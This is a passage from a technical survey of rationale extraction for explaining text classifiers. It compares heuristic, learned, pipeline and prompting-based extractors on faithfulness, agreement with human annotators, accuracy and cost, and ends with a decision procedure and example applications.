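A trained network tends to produce larger representations for inputs with features it has learned to use than for unfamiliar inputs. In the same mixing experiment, the norm grew faster as the share of gold words increased. N2R trains the extractor with this loss and the predictor with ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives token F1 for GRU models that selected about 15 per cent of the words, averaged over five seeds.

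| Dataset | Lei and colleagues | A2I | N2R | N2R with mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

N2R's gains are modest but consistent, and combining the two objectives worked best. A2I beat the original pipeline by only 0.3 to 1.8 points here, so its earlier nine-point gain was probably partly due to the seed or settings. With BERT on beer appearance, N2R scored 49.9 and Lei and colleagues' method scored 25.2, although the 25.2 comes from another paper.

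The norm removes the extractor's direct reward for signalling the label, but the extractor's selections could still encode it. The predictor still trains on those selections. If the predictor learns early to rely on full stops, they may produce large representations, and training would then reward the extractor for continuing to select them.

### Rationales that look right

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a failure called the dominant selector, which is harder to notice than a code made of punctuation. In the paper's invented example, a reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is short. The extractor has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But it has also trained on human rationales, and people would avoid giving such a reason,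 so it selects "disappointed" instead. The predictor then outputs "negative" from that word. Anyone who checks the rationale sees an innocent misreading rather than a prejudice about a country.

In this case the rationale contains a real word with a relevant meaning, and plausibility training made the problem worse. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness, as researchers usually define it for pipelines, is too weak a requirement. The extractor may have made a hidden decision of its own, so a pipeline does not guarantee that the rationale is what people assume, either a summary of the text that the predictor uses to decide or evidence for a decision already made.

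They propose reversing the order, in a design they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The extractor selects words as evidence for that class.
3. The same predictor reads only those words, and the rationale counts as valid only if the class stays the same.

The decision comes first, so the selection cannot influence it. The design also avoids the loss of accuracy found in pipelines. The predictor is trained on randomly chosen words as well as full texts, much like the evaluator in EVAL-X. But the design loses the exclusion guarantee, since the prediction may depend on any word in the text. Verification is also a weak test, because it checks whether the selected words are enough for the prediction, not whether they caused it. In the example, "disappointed" might pass even if the predictor had relied on "Iran".

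### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Whether a code is an unfaithful explanation depends on what the rationale is meant to explain. "The" is a correct explanation of the predictor, because the predictor relied on that word, but it is wrong as an explanation of why reviews like this one are positive.

Many pipelines aim to find the words that connect a text with its label, whichever model makes the prediction. Liu and colleagues call this aim "data-centric". Someone might use such rationales to study what separates good reviews from bad ones, or to clean a dataset before training another model on it. Post hoc extractors such as Integrated Gradients and DiffMask aim instead to explain a particular model's predictions.

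Agreement with gold rationales is a reasonable way to judge a data-centric method, but it doesn't measure faithfulness to a model. A high F1 for A2R or N2R therefore doesn't make either a better choice than a gradient formula for explaining a classifier already in use.

### Do heuristic extractors escape the problem?

An extractor and a predictor can develop a shared code when the predictor trains on the extractor's selections. Post hoc heuristics and learned extractors trained against a fixed task model, as in DiffMask, avoid this risk because the model does not learn from their selections. A learned extractor could still exploit the fixed model's odd behavior on text fragments.

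FRESH's predictor can learn the answer from which words are selected, even when a heuristic selects them. The support model has read the whole text, and its scores can reflect its own prediction. Suppose its gradients happen to be largest at the first word when it predicts "positive" and at the last word when it predicts "negative". Nobody trained the heuristic to produce this pattern, but the predictor can learn to use it. Jethani and colleagues make the same point about ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains a model on selected features, because the retrained model can learn whatever code the selections contain.

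Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such signals by training a recurrent network to predict each pipeline's decisions from the mask alone, which marks the selected positions but leaves out the words.

| Dataset | Guessing | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | Not reported | 54.2 |
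| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | Not reported | 38.9 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | Not reported | 58.4 |

The label could be predicted from FRESH's masks better than by guessing on every dataset, so separate training did not remove the signal. The signal was weaker than in the jointly trained pipelines on four of the five datasets and stronger on Evidence Inference. The four weaker results fit the idea that joint training can strengthen a code for the label, while a fixed formula can produce one only by accident.

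Some of the signal may be harmless, because a mask is as long as its text and news articles on different topics may differ in length. Jacovi and Goldberg also predicted the decisions on AGNews from length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. These features scored 41.4 when taken from the full text, compared with 43.3 for FRESH's rationales and 46.8 for those of Lei and colleagues, so selection added only a few points. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that a readable signal doesn't prove that the predictor used it. Running FRESH's rationales through a predictor trained on random subsets would be a more direct test, because such a predictor cannot have learned the code.

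## Agreement with human judgement, and extraction by prompting

Human readers can catch some failures that accuracy figures don't show. If the rationale for a glowing review is the word "the", a reader can tell that something is wrong, even if the pipeline is 100 per cent accurate. But an extractor that has learned to mark convincing words may keep marking them whatever the model does.

### What gold rationales teach an extractor

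In their 2022 experiments with BigBird, Chan and colleagues also measured how well each extractor's scores agreed with gold rationales. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on a scale of 0 to 100. Dual LM and Shared LM learned from gold rationales, while the gradient and IG used none.

| Dataset | Gradient | IG, 3 steps | Dual LM | Shared LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 58.9 | 49.9 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
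| Movies | 13.3 | 8.9 | 93.7 | 91.7 |
| CoS-E | 37.3 | 40.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| MultiRC | 22.3 | 18.7 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| e-SNLI | 59.8 | 47.8 | 87.0 | 87.6 |

The learned extractors led by more than 20 points on every dataset. The rough approximation of IG explains much less of the gap here than it did for faithfulness. With 1,000 steps, IG reached 58.6 on SST, which closes only about a quarter of the distance to Dual LM. Random scores reached 44.9 on SST, apparently because annotators marked a large share of the words in these short sentences, so three-step IG was not far above chance. (The Movies figures are hard to compare with other work, since DeYoung and colleagues' random scores on film reviews reached 25.9 on this scale, more than either heuristic here.)

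Chan and colleagues' tables also show, apparently unintentionally, how little this agreement depends on the task model. They include DLM-P, which is Dual LM without the faithfulness losses, and FRESH+P, a pipeline whose extractor learned from gold rationales. The two have the same AUPRC to two decimal places on all five datasets, presumably because they use the same trained extractor. On CoS-E, the task model in DLM-P answered 64.1 per cent of the questions correctly, while the predictor in FRESH+P answered 20.4 per cent, about what guessing would give. Despite this difference, both scored 76.07 for agreement with people, so the metric doesn't measure whether the rationale explains the model.

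Learned extractors need very few annotations if they only have to mark what people would mark. Chan and colleagues repeated the training with gold rationales for only 0.5 per cent of the SST training set, or 35 sentences. Both learned extractors still reached an AUPRC of around 75, far above any heuristic. When they removed annotations from CoS-E, where 0.5 per cent is 44 questions, agreement declined just as slowly.

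Part of the explanation is how they built the training batches. Half of each batch came from the annotated examples and half from the rest, and the plausibility loss ignored the unannotated half. Each pass through the data therefore used every unannotated sentence once and each of the 35 annotated ones about 200 times. That much repetition would normally make memorisation likely, but it seems to work here because the pre-trained model already encodes a lot about which words express an opinion and needs only a few examples of how annotators mark them. Thirty-five examples may not be enough for court judgments, where it takes training to recognise the evidence at all.

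### What readers did with the rationales

Chan and colleagues then showed five annotators 50 random SST sentences. The annotators saw each sentence with some words highlighted, guessed whether the model had classified it as positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a second task, they also saw the model's prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlighted words fitted it. Every method highlighted the same number of words as the gold rationale.

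| Highlighted words | Correct guesses, % | Confidence | Fit with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 ± 3.4 | 3.02 | Not rated |
| Dual LM | 83.6 ± 5.4 | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 80.8 ± 9.7 | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| AA-FP | 72.0 ± 7.8 | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2 ± 4.7 | 2.83 | 2.97 |
| Gold rationales | 81.2 ± 3.0 | 2.88 | 4.00 |

SGT+P and AA-FP are the two systems that train the task model to suit IG, here with gold rationales added. Dual LM beat SGT+P by 2.8 points on guessing, but that is well within the spread, so the study doesn't show that either is better on this measure. Agreement between annotators was also low. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for fit.

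People did best with no highlighting at all. Chan and colleagues scored this condition and the gold rationales against the true label rather than the model's label, because neither comes from a model. But the two labels rarely differ, since BigBird classifies about 94 per cent of SST sentences correctly. A sample of 50 sentences would contain about three errors. Anyone who reads the sentence can guess what such a model will output, so highlighting can add very little. A more useful study would oversample the model's mistakes, where a reader needs the explanation.

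A2R+P, the A2R pipeline with an extractor that learned from gold rationales, did worst, even though its AUPRC on SST was 85.6, practically the same as Dual LM's. For the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", the gold rationale and Dual LM's rationale included "bad" and "ridiculous". A2R+P produces similar selections, but its predictor classified the sentence as positive, and all five annotators gave the fit the lowest possible rating. A person who sees "bad" highlighted will guess "negative" and feel sure about it. Confidence was higher with A2R+P's rationales than with any other model's.

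The pipeline guarantee didn't help, because knowing which words a predictor read doesn't reveal what it made of them.

Still, this explanation alone cannot account for a figure as low as 41.2 per cent. Chan and colleagues report that A2R+P classified 81.3 per cent of SST sentences correctly, so people who always gave the true label would match its predictions about 81 per cent of the time. Either the 50 sentences were very unusual or the study used a much worse version of the model than the one in the main table. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, although the example is sound.

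In a 2020 user study, Jain and colleagues asked people to do what FRESH's predictor does, which is to predict the label from the rationale alone. The study used 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, with three crowdworkers for each rationale. Each pair in the table gives the result for contiguous text first, then for scattered words. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Source of the words | Movies, % correct | Movies, readability (1–5) | MultiRC, % correct | MultiRC, readability (1–5) |
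|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | 99 | 3.82 | 87 | 4.16 |
| FRESH | 92 / 87 | 3.88 / 3.63 | 69 / 65 | 3.68 / 2.50 |
| Lei and colleagues | 88 / 84 | 4.17 / 2.90 | 57 / 66 | 3.63 / 2.19 |
| Random words | 84 / 65 | 3.80 / 2.07 | 65 / 58 | 3.49 / 2.39 |

Annotators rated contiguous text easier to read in every comparison, often by more than a point, and classified it more accurately in all but one. The trained BERT predictors, however, were slightly more accurate overall with scattered top-k words. Choosing a cutting rule by the predictor's accuracy may therefore lead to one that people find harder to use.

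The results on rationale quality are less impressive when compared with the random baseline. On MultiRC, contiguous text from FRESH gave 69 per cent and a random stretch of the passage gave 65. With 100 questions, a four-point gap is well within chance. Even on film reviews, people did well with a random stretch, because 30 per cent of a review usually reveals what the critic thought. These data support little beyond Jain and colleagues' conclusion that faithfulness and plausibility can occur together but need not.

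### Is plausibility a merit?

The UNIREX composite weights plausibility and faithfulness equally by default, whereas Jain and colleagues call plausibility secondary. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also ranks faithfulness higher, because the words crucial to a model can differ from those people would mark.

The best argument against rewarding plausibility is that it tends to remove warnings a reader could act on. A faithful rationale is useful partly because it can look wrong. In Dai and Goebel's example of a model that predicts cancer from a hospital's name, a doctor who sees the name marked will stop trusting the model. An extractor trained on doctors' annotations would mark the symptoms instead, and the doctor would not learn that the model relies on the hospital's name.

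Models that do a task well often rely on the words people would choose, which is an argument in favour of plausibility. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned three open language models on three classification tasks, then counted how often masking the human-marked words changed the prediction. In eight of the nine combinations, it did so at least as often as masking the words chosen by any extractor they tested. So agreement with people is some evidence of faithfulness when a model is competent and its training data has no shortcuts. It is not reliable evidence when the model makes a mistake or uses a hidden shortcut, which are the cases an explanation is supposed to expose.

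Unbroken, readable passages make any rationale easier to use, and the MaRC experiments suggest that they can be had with little loss of faithfulness. Preferring them concerns only the form of a rationale, whereas rewarding agreement with gold rationales also steers its content towards the reasons human annotators chose. That reward makes sense if the goal is to point a human reviewer to the relevant parts of a document, regardless of how the model used them. If the goal is to explain the model, a convincing rationale helps only when it is also faithful, so faithfulness has to be checked first.

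### Training the task model on human rationales

Developers can try to make rationales more plausible without using an extractor that imitates annotators. They can keep the heuristic and train the task model to rely on the words people marked. If this works, the heuristic's scores should become more plausible because the model has changed, and they would still be computed from that model. Resck and colleagues used human rationales in training to make post hoc explanations of text classifiers more plausible, as Brandl and Eberle (2024) note in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*.

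AA-FP is UNIREX's version of the idea, and it failed. Its IG scores had an AUPRC of 47.6 on SST, compared with 49.9 for IG on a normally trained model. On the other datasets it was within a few points above or below that baseline. On CoS-E it improved on the baseline, from 40.1 to 45.2, but AA-F reached 47.0 without gold rationales. Chan and colleagues blame the attribution algorithm's lack of parameters. When they added a small trainable network to combine IG's values into token scores, AUPRC on SST rose to 54.8, still below that of an ordinary gradient.

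Attention regularisation is a more direct method. The loss is

L = L_c + λL_r

where L_c is the classification loss and L_r measures the distance between the model's attention and a target made from the human rationale. A common way to make the target is to apply a softmax to the annotators' ones and zeros. For the ten-word review with "acting is superb" marked, each marked word gets e/(3e + 7), or about 0.18, and each of the others gets 0.07. The three marked words together should therefore receive 54 per cent of the attention. In a long document with few marked words, the target is nearly flat.

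In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this on BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, with a control that earlier studies had left out. They trained some models to attend to randomly chosen words, using the same number of words as the annotators had marked and avoiding the annotators' choices where possible. The random words often improved classification about as much as the human rationales did. The gains were largest with small training sets, and Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the extra loss acts as noise that slows overfitting.

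They also applied SHAP to the trained models, and its explanations did not follow the changes in attention. They take this to mean that the training had changed where the models attend without directly changing how they decide. A 2025 study by Ferreira and colleagues, which they cite, likewise found that regularised models relied no more on human-marked words than ordinary models did. These findings count against trying to make heuristic scores more plausible this way, and they support Bastings and Filippova's case against reading attention as an explanation.

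Human rationales did beat random words in one setting. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in up to three quarters of 500 film reviews, so that exclamation marks went with positive reviews and question marks with negative ones. They then tested the models on reviews in which the punctuation suggested the wrong label. Attention training with human rationales made the models less sensitive to such strong shortcuts than training with random words did. Training with human rationales may therefore be worth trying when a developer suspects a specific shortcut, as long as a comparison with random words confirms that the annotations are responsible for any gain.

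### Asking the model to quote its own reasons

Instruction-tuned language models allow a third kind of extractor, in which a user asks the model to classify a text and then asks which words were decisive. This method uses neither a hand-designed formula nor a model trained specifically for extraction. Prompting also works on models that are available only through a company's interface, where users can't compute gradients.

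The answer is a list of words, usually without scores. It may contain the wrong number of words, or words that aren't in the text. The model generates the list in a separate step, which might not have access to what produced the classification.

Brandl and Eberle tested four open models: Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with 8 billion each, and Mistral with 7 billion. The tasks were film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, and claims about climate change with evidence from Wikipedia. They measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

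κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented review, suppose annotators marked "acting is superb" and a model selected "but", "acting" and "superb". The two selections agree on eight of the ten words. Two random selections of three words would agree on 58 per cent of the words on average, so κ is (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.52, while token F1 is 0.67.

On English film sentences, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On the news articles it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour. It was higher for excessive overtime and for violence, which have obvious keywords, than for abuse of vulnerability. On the climate claims it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but kappa between the human annotators was only 0.36.

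Fayyaz and colleagues directly compared prompting with attribution, using Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their tasks were e-SNLI, FEVER (which checks claims against evidence) and MedicalBios (about 100 short biographies to sort by medical occupation). They asked each model for as many words as the annotators had marked, and took the same number from each of three attribution methods (attention, the gradient, and input times gradient). The table gives results after fine-tuning. "Flips" is the percentage of predictions that changed when the chosen words were masked, and the attribution columns give the best result from the three methods.

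| Task and model | F1 with humans, prompting | F1 with humans, attribution | Flips, prompting | Flips, attribution | Flips, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Mistral | 35.3 | 49.7 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 2 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 33.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 30.0 | 49.2 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 |
| FEVER, Mistral | 26.5 | 40.4 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| FEVER, Llama 2 | 20.4 | 38.5 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 7.0 |
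| FEVER, Llama 3 | 32.6 | 36.3 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| MedicalBios, Mistral | 45.0 | 46.9 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 2.7 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 2 | 50.5 | 35.4 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| MedicalBios, Llama 3 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 0.9 |

Attribution was more faithful in all nine cases. Input times gradient alone was also more faithful in all nine, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best method afterwards. Attribution agreed better with people in seven cases. Some margins are tiny, such as the last one for flips, which amounts to about three biographies, but the gaps on e-SNLI are large.

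Prompting did worse than random words on e-SNLI for two of the models. If the models had no information about their own reasons, the words they chose should have done as well as random ones, so there must be another cause. Fayyaz and colleagues point out that models sometimes return too few words, or words that aren't in the input, which leaves less to mask. Part of the measured unfaithfulness is therefore a failure to follow instructions, and larger models might do better. When prompted, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more than any of the open models did, with an F1 of 52.5 on e-SNLI and 60.8 on MedicalBios. Its faithfulness is unknown because Fayyaz and colleagues reported flip rates only for the open models.

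Fine-tuning itself may also have hurt prompting. On e-SNLI, the rationales Llama 3 gave when prompted agreed less with human rationales after fine-tuning (F1 fell from 43.1 to 30.0), while those extracted with input times gradient agreed more (F1 rose from 44.6 to 49.2).

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Brandl and Eberle reached the opposite conclusion about faithfulness. On film sentences and news articles, they masked more and more tokens and measured how far the model's preference for its original answer fell. The prompted selections produced the steepest early drop, especially over the first 5 to 10 per cent of tokens. These selections beat input times gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and did at least as well as human rationales.

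The order of masking explains much of this. A prompted selection has no ranking, so Brandl and Eberle created one by trying the selected tokens, masking the ones that reduced the model's preference most, and repeating. This procedure searched for the best possible result on the quantity they were measuring, whereas the attribution methods used their own rankings. When Brandl and Eberle masked the prompted selections in random order, the sharp early drop disappeared. The comparison with human rationales is fairer because they ordered those with the same search.

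Their attribution scores also covered the whole prompt, including the instructions and special tokens. LRP and input times gradient often gave the highest scores to the start-of-text marker, or to news agency names and dates. Models need such markers to process their input, so the scores may be accurate, but they don't help someone who wants to know which words in an article indicated forced labour. Fayyaz and colleagues compared equal numbers of words per text, which makes this problem less likely.

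Another difference is that Brandl and Eberle did not fine-tune their models and examined only correct predictions, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues included incorrect ones. Before fine-tuning, Fayyaz and colleagues' models were close to guessing on e-SNLI, and some gave the same answer to most examples. Masking the entire text never changed Mistral's prediction on that dataset, so no extractor could have scored well. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier studies of prompting found that faithfulness depended on the model and the task.

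Before fine-tuning, their models worked well only on MedicalBios, where neither prompting nor attribution was consistently better. For Llama 3, masking the words the model picked when prompted changed 36.9 per cent of predictions, compared with 28.8 per cent for the best attribution method. This fits Brandl and Eberle's findings. For Llama 2 and Mistral, attribution was ahead by 17 and 11 points. Part of the disagreement therefore remains after allowing for the search, and it varies with the model.

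On this evidence, the words a model selects when prompted are reasonable candidates for an explanation but a poor explanation on their own. Masking them one at a time gives a deletion test on a short list. Brandl and Eberle did something close to this, and their results show that the list often contains words that matter. Showing that prompting finds these words better than attribution does would require restricting attribution to the text and applying the same search to its top words. Neither study included a learned extractor such as AT2, which beat gradients on generative models and might be a stronger baseline.

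## Cost, task accuracy and choosing an extractor

A heuristic extractor needs no setup but takes time on every text, whereas a learned extractor takes most of its time in training. Which takes less time overall therefore depends on how many predictions need explaining. A learned extractor may also need annotations and a search for good settings, and some designs make the task model less accurate.

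### Running times and the break-even point

Chan and colleagues timed IG and their own learned extractors on SST. They don't report the unit or hardware, but the figures are almost certainly seconds per sentence. Each extra IG step adds about 0.0019. In seconds, that is about two milliseconds, a plausible time for a forward and backward pass through BigBird.

| Extractor | Seconds per sentence | Time for the 1,821 test sentences | Explanations that repay one hour of training Dual LM |
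|---|---|---|---|
| IG, 3 steps | 0.0079 | 14 seconds | 508,000 |
| IG, 10 steps | 0.0208 | 38 seconds | 180,000 |
| IG, 50 steps | 0.0954 | 2 min 54 s | 38,000 |
| IG, 1,000 steps | 1.88 | 57 minutes | 1,900 |
| Dual LM | 0.00085 | Under 2 seconds | |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

explanations needed = extra training time / (heuristic's time per text − learned extractor's time per text)

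For 50-step IG, the break-even point is 3,600 / (0.0954 − 0.00085), or about 38,000 explanations. A service that explains 100,000 predictions a day would recover the hour of training within the first day. Against three-step IG it would take five days, but three steps approximate IG badly, so the comparison with 50 steps is more useful. The table leaves out the plain gradient, which was more faithful than three-step IG on all five of Chan and colleagues' datasets. Its time per sentence, extrapolated from the IG times, would be at most about 0.004 seconds, so an hour of training would save time overall only after a million explanations or more.

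An extra hour of training is a modest assumption for UNIREX, which with five rationale lengths runs the task model on each training text 11 times instead of once. If ordinary training takes six minutes, the ten extra runs per text add about an hour.

The same trade-off applies to amortization, which leaves the task model unchanged. In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) trained networks to reproduce IG or Shapley scores for four text classifiers. The heuristics took 2 hours 15 minutes to 48 hours to explain the test sets, while the trained explainers took 2 to 7 minutes. Training took 2 hours 15 minutes to 7 hours. The comparison somewhat favours the trained explainers, because they processed texts in batches while the heuristics handled one text at a time.

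Explaining a classifier's predictions can take more computation than training it. In Schwarzenberg and colleagues' example, training on 100,000 texts for ten epochs takes at least two million forward and backward passes. IG with 20 steps takes 40 passes per text, so it reaches two million after 50,000 explanations. Shapley sampling with 20 token orderings takes 10,240 passes for a 512-token text and reaches two million after about 195 explanations.

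Amortization takes compute beyond training the explainer, because the developer first has to run the heuristic on the training texts. One of the explainers learned from 20-step IG scores for 25,000 film reviews, which took a million passes to compute. Each later explanation saves 39 passes, so it takes about 25,600 explanations to offset the scoring alone. If the training scores come from the full heuristic, a trained explainer can't reduce total compute until it has explained at least as many texts as it learned from.

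Rougher training scores can lower this number. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that if noisy scores are correct on average, then

average squared error on noisy scores = average squared error on exact scores + variance of the noise

The variance doesn't depend on the explainer, so the same explainer minimises both errors. A developer could therefore sample one order per text for Shapley values instead of 20, which cuts the computation for the scores by 95 per cent, although the added noise slows training. Covert and colleagues report that this approach is often about ten times faster than existing methods. Using fewer steps for IG is riskier because its error is systematic.

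*Learn to Rank* (2026) measured how many explanations a learned explainer must produce before the time it saves makes up for its training time, though for an image classifier. Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, and the break-even point was roughly 1,000, 14,000 or 19,000 explanations, depending on which slower method the explainer replaced. A lighter training procedure took about 2 hours with little loss of quality. No one appears to have published such measurements for a recent text model.

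A more efficient heuristic may also make training unnecessary. *Efficient XAI Techniques*, a survey by Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), compared ways of estimating Shapley values on a tabular dataset with 13 features. Ordinary sampling took 0.99 seconds per example. SHEAR, which speeds up the calculation for each example separately and needs no trained explainer, cut this by over 98 per cent to 0.014 seconds, with a slightly lower error. CoRTX, a trained explainer, took 0.00015 seconds, but its error was more than three times as high.

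### Annotation, tuning and upkeep

Chan and colleagues say that gold rationales can be expensive to annotate but give no price. The cost depends on the text. If marking a film-review sentence takes 30 seconds, the 35 sentences that were enough on SST take less than 20 minutes. If marking a medical report takes 20 minutes, 35 reports take a specialist nearly 12 hours, and 35 may not be enough.

Tuning can take more compute than training. Chan and colleagues tried three values for each of the three loss weights, which makes 27 combinations. If every run adds an hour, the full search saves time overall only after about a million explanations compared with 50-step IG, or nearly 14 million compared with three-step IG. Chan and colleagues found that 0.5 usually worked best for both faithfulness weights, so a developer could start there and vary only the plausibility weight, which takes three runs.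 Heuristics also have settings, such as the baseline for IG, but changing them requires no training.

Whenever a team updates its task model, it also has to retrain or at least recheck a learned extractor. If it updates the model every month, it has to reach the break-even number within a month. A heuristic works on the updated model immediately.

### Effects on task accuracy

Post hoc extraction leaves accuracy unchanged, but the other designs can reduce it, as Chan and colleagues' 2022 results with BigBird show. The table gives accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets. FRESH and A2R are both pipelines, and neither used gold rationales. FRESH received its rationales from IG, and A2R has an additional attention-based predictor.

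| Dataset | Unmodified model | AA-F | Dual LM | Shared LM | FRESH | A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Movies | 95.3 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 79.8 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 | 66.2 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.7 |

Dual LM lost at most 2.3 points and Shared LM at most 1.5, so training a classifier to suit a learned extractor reduced accuracy only slightly on these test sets. The pipelines lost far more. FRESH fell 15 points below the unmodified model on SST and nearly to chance on CoS-E, but lost only 1.3 points on Movies. Its two smallest losses were on the datasets with long texts, Movies and MultiRC. A long review often repeats its verdict, so a selection can miss several important words and still contain the answer. This is less likely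 with a short question, which repeats less information.

These figures may understate FRESH's performance, because its accuracy depends heavily on the score used to choose the words, and Chan and colleagues used three-step IG.

Training the extractor in the FRESH pipeline on gold rationales lowered F1 from 94.0 to 74.8 on Movies, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and from 64.5 to 38.4 on MultiRC. People classified 99 per cent of film reviews correctly from human rationales, so the marked words probably did not cause the drop. Chan and colleagues don't explain it. Anyone who adds annotations to a pipeline should compare its accuracy with and without them.

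### The rule in UNIREX

Chan and colleagues recommend a learned extractor to users who want both faithfulness and plausibility and have some gold rationales. They assume that the developer can retrain the task model, so their advice doesn't suit anyone who has to explain a model already in use. They also don't consider how many explanations are needed, whether gradients are available, whether the data changes, or whether the prediction has to depend only on the displayed words. Developers without gold rationales can still use learned extraction. Amortized explainers are trained on a heuristic's scores, and the RTP, Brinner and Zarrieß's single self-trained model, is trained on ordinary class labels.

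### A decision procedure

The questions below start with the requirements that exclude the most options.

1. Must the extractor explain an existing model unchanged? If so, use a heuristic and go to question 4. UNIREX, the pipelines and the RTP would all produce a different model. Don't train the extractor on gold rationales, because it would learn what people mark and nothing about this model.

2. Must the prediction provably rest on the displayed text alone? If so, use a select-then-predict pipeline, since only this design withholds the other words from the predictor. FRESH is the safer first choice because its results vary less between training runs. If the guarantee isn't essential, the loss of accuracy is a good reason to avoid pipelines.

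3. Are gold rationales available, and should the highlighted words match what people would mark? If both are true, train a learned extractor alongside a task model that reads the full text. Shared LM is a sensible default because it lost less accuracy and had better sufficiency on SST. If either is false, apply a heuristic to an ordinary classifier. A team that is building a new classifier can also try the RTP, whose results are strong but come from one research group and two datasets.

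4. How many explanations are needed, and how fast? For up to tens of thousands, with nobody waiting, use a heuristic with enough computation, such as IG with at least 50 steps. For hundreds of thousands, or when a reader expects an immediate answer, try the plain gradient first. If it fails the checks described below, train an explainer to reproduce a slower heuristic and keep the slower one for disputed cases.

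5. Are gradients accessible? If so, the gradient norm and IG are both worth testing on BERT-like models. On generative models, where gradients have often failed, deletion or AT2's trained combination of attention heads is a better start. If the interface returns only probabilities, use deletion, LIME or sampled Shapley values. If it returns only text, ask the model which words were decisive, then mask them and see whether the answer changes.

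6. Will the data change? If so, lean towards a heuristic, because it calculates each score from the model's behaviour on the new text. A trained explainer has no such link, and Schwarzenberg and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees its accuracy on new data. A small shift may be harmless. Dual LM's task model, trained on SST, classified 92.4 per cent of Yelp reviews and 89.4 per cent of Amazon reviews correctly, close to the 92.5 and 91.1 of a normally trained model. Whatever the choice, repeat the comparison with random words on the new data.

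### Three applications

Suppose an auditor must check whether a deployed BERT classifier rejects job applications for improper reasons. The model can't be changed, so the auditor should use a heuristic. At the speed measured on SST, 50-step IG would take about three minutes for a sample of 2,000 decisions, and 1,000-step IG about an hour. Applications are longer than film-review sentences, but training an explainer would not be justified even if IG took ten times as long. The auditor should not choose the method with the most convincing rationales, because a rationale that correctly reveals an improper reason may look unconvincing. If the company offers only an interface that returns probabilities, the auditor can delete one word at a time, which takes 201 calls for a 200-word application, or 402,000 for the sample. Deleting whole sentences first, then single words within the sentences that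 matter, would take far fewer.

A company that wants to highlight text for content moderators has different needs. Its moderators have marked a few dozen comments, it can retrain its classifier, and the highlights mainly have to direct attention to the right passage. These conditions favor Shared LM or Dual LM. At 500,000 comments a day, 50-step IG would take about 13 hours of computing time a day and Dual LM about 7 minutes, again at SST speeds. The computing time saved would make up for an hour of training in less than two hours of traffic, and for the full 27-run search in about two days.

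Having only a few dozen examples is a bigger risk for testing than for training. If the company holds out ten of them, a single odd comment can shift the result noticeably, so it should annotate another hundred or so just for evaluation. Abusive slang also changes, and 35 film-review sentences are a poor guide to how many examples new slang will require. The interface should present the highlights as passages worth reading. When a user appeals and asks why a comment was flagged, the company should run a slower heuristic on it, because the learned highlights may show what a moderator would have marked instead of what the classifier used.

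A hospital that wants to classify long medical documents from short excerpts, so that a doctor can check everything the predictor read, needs a pipeline. FRESH with unbroken passages is a good first version because people read those more easily. BigBird accepts up to 4,096 tokens, but the medical trial reports in ERASER average 4,761, so many documents would need cutting before the support model could score them. MIL-BERT, which selects whole windows, is an alternative when the evidence is in one place.

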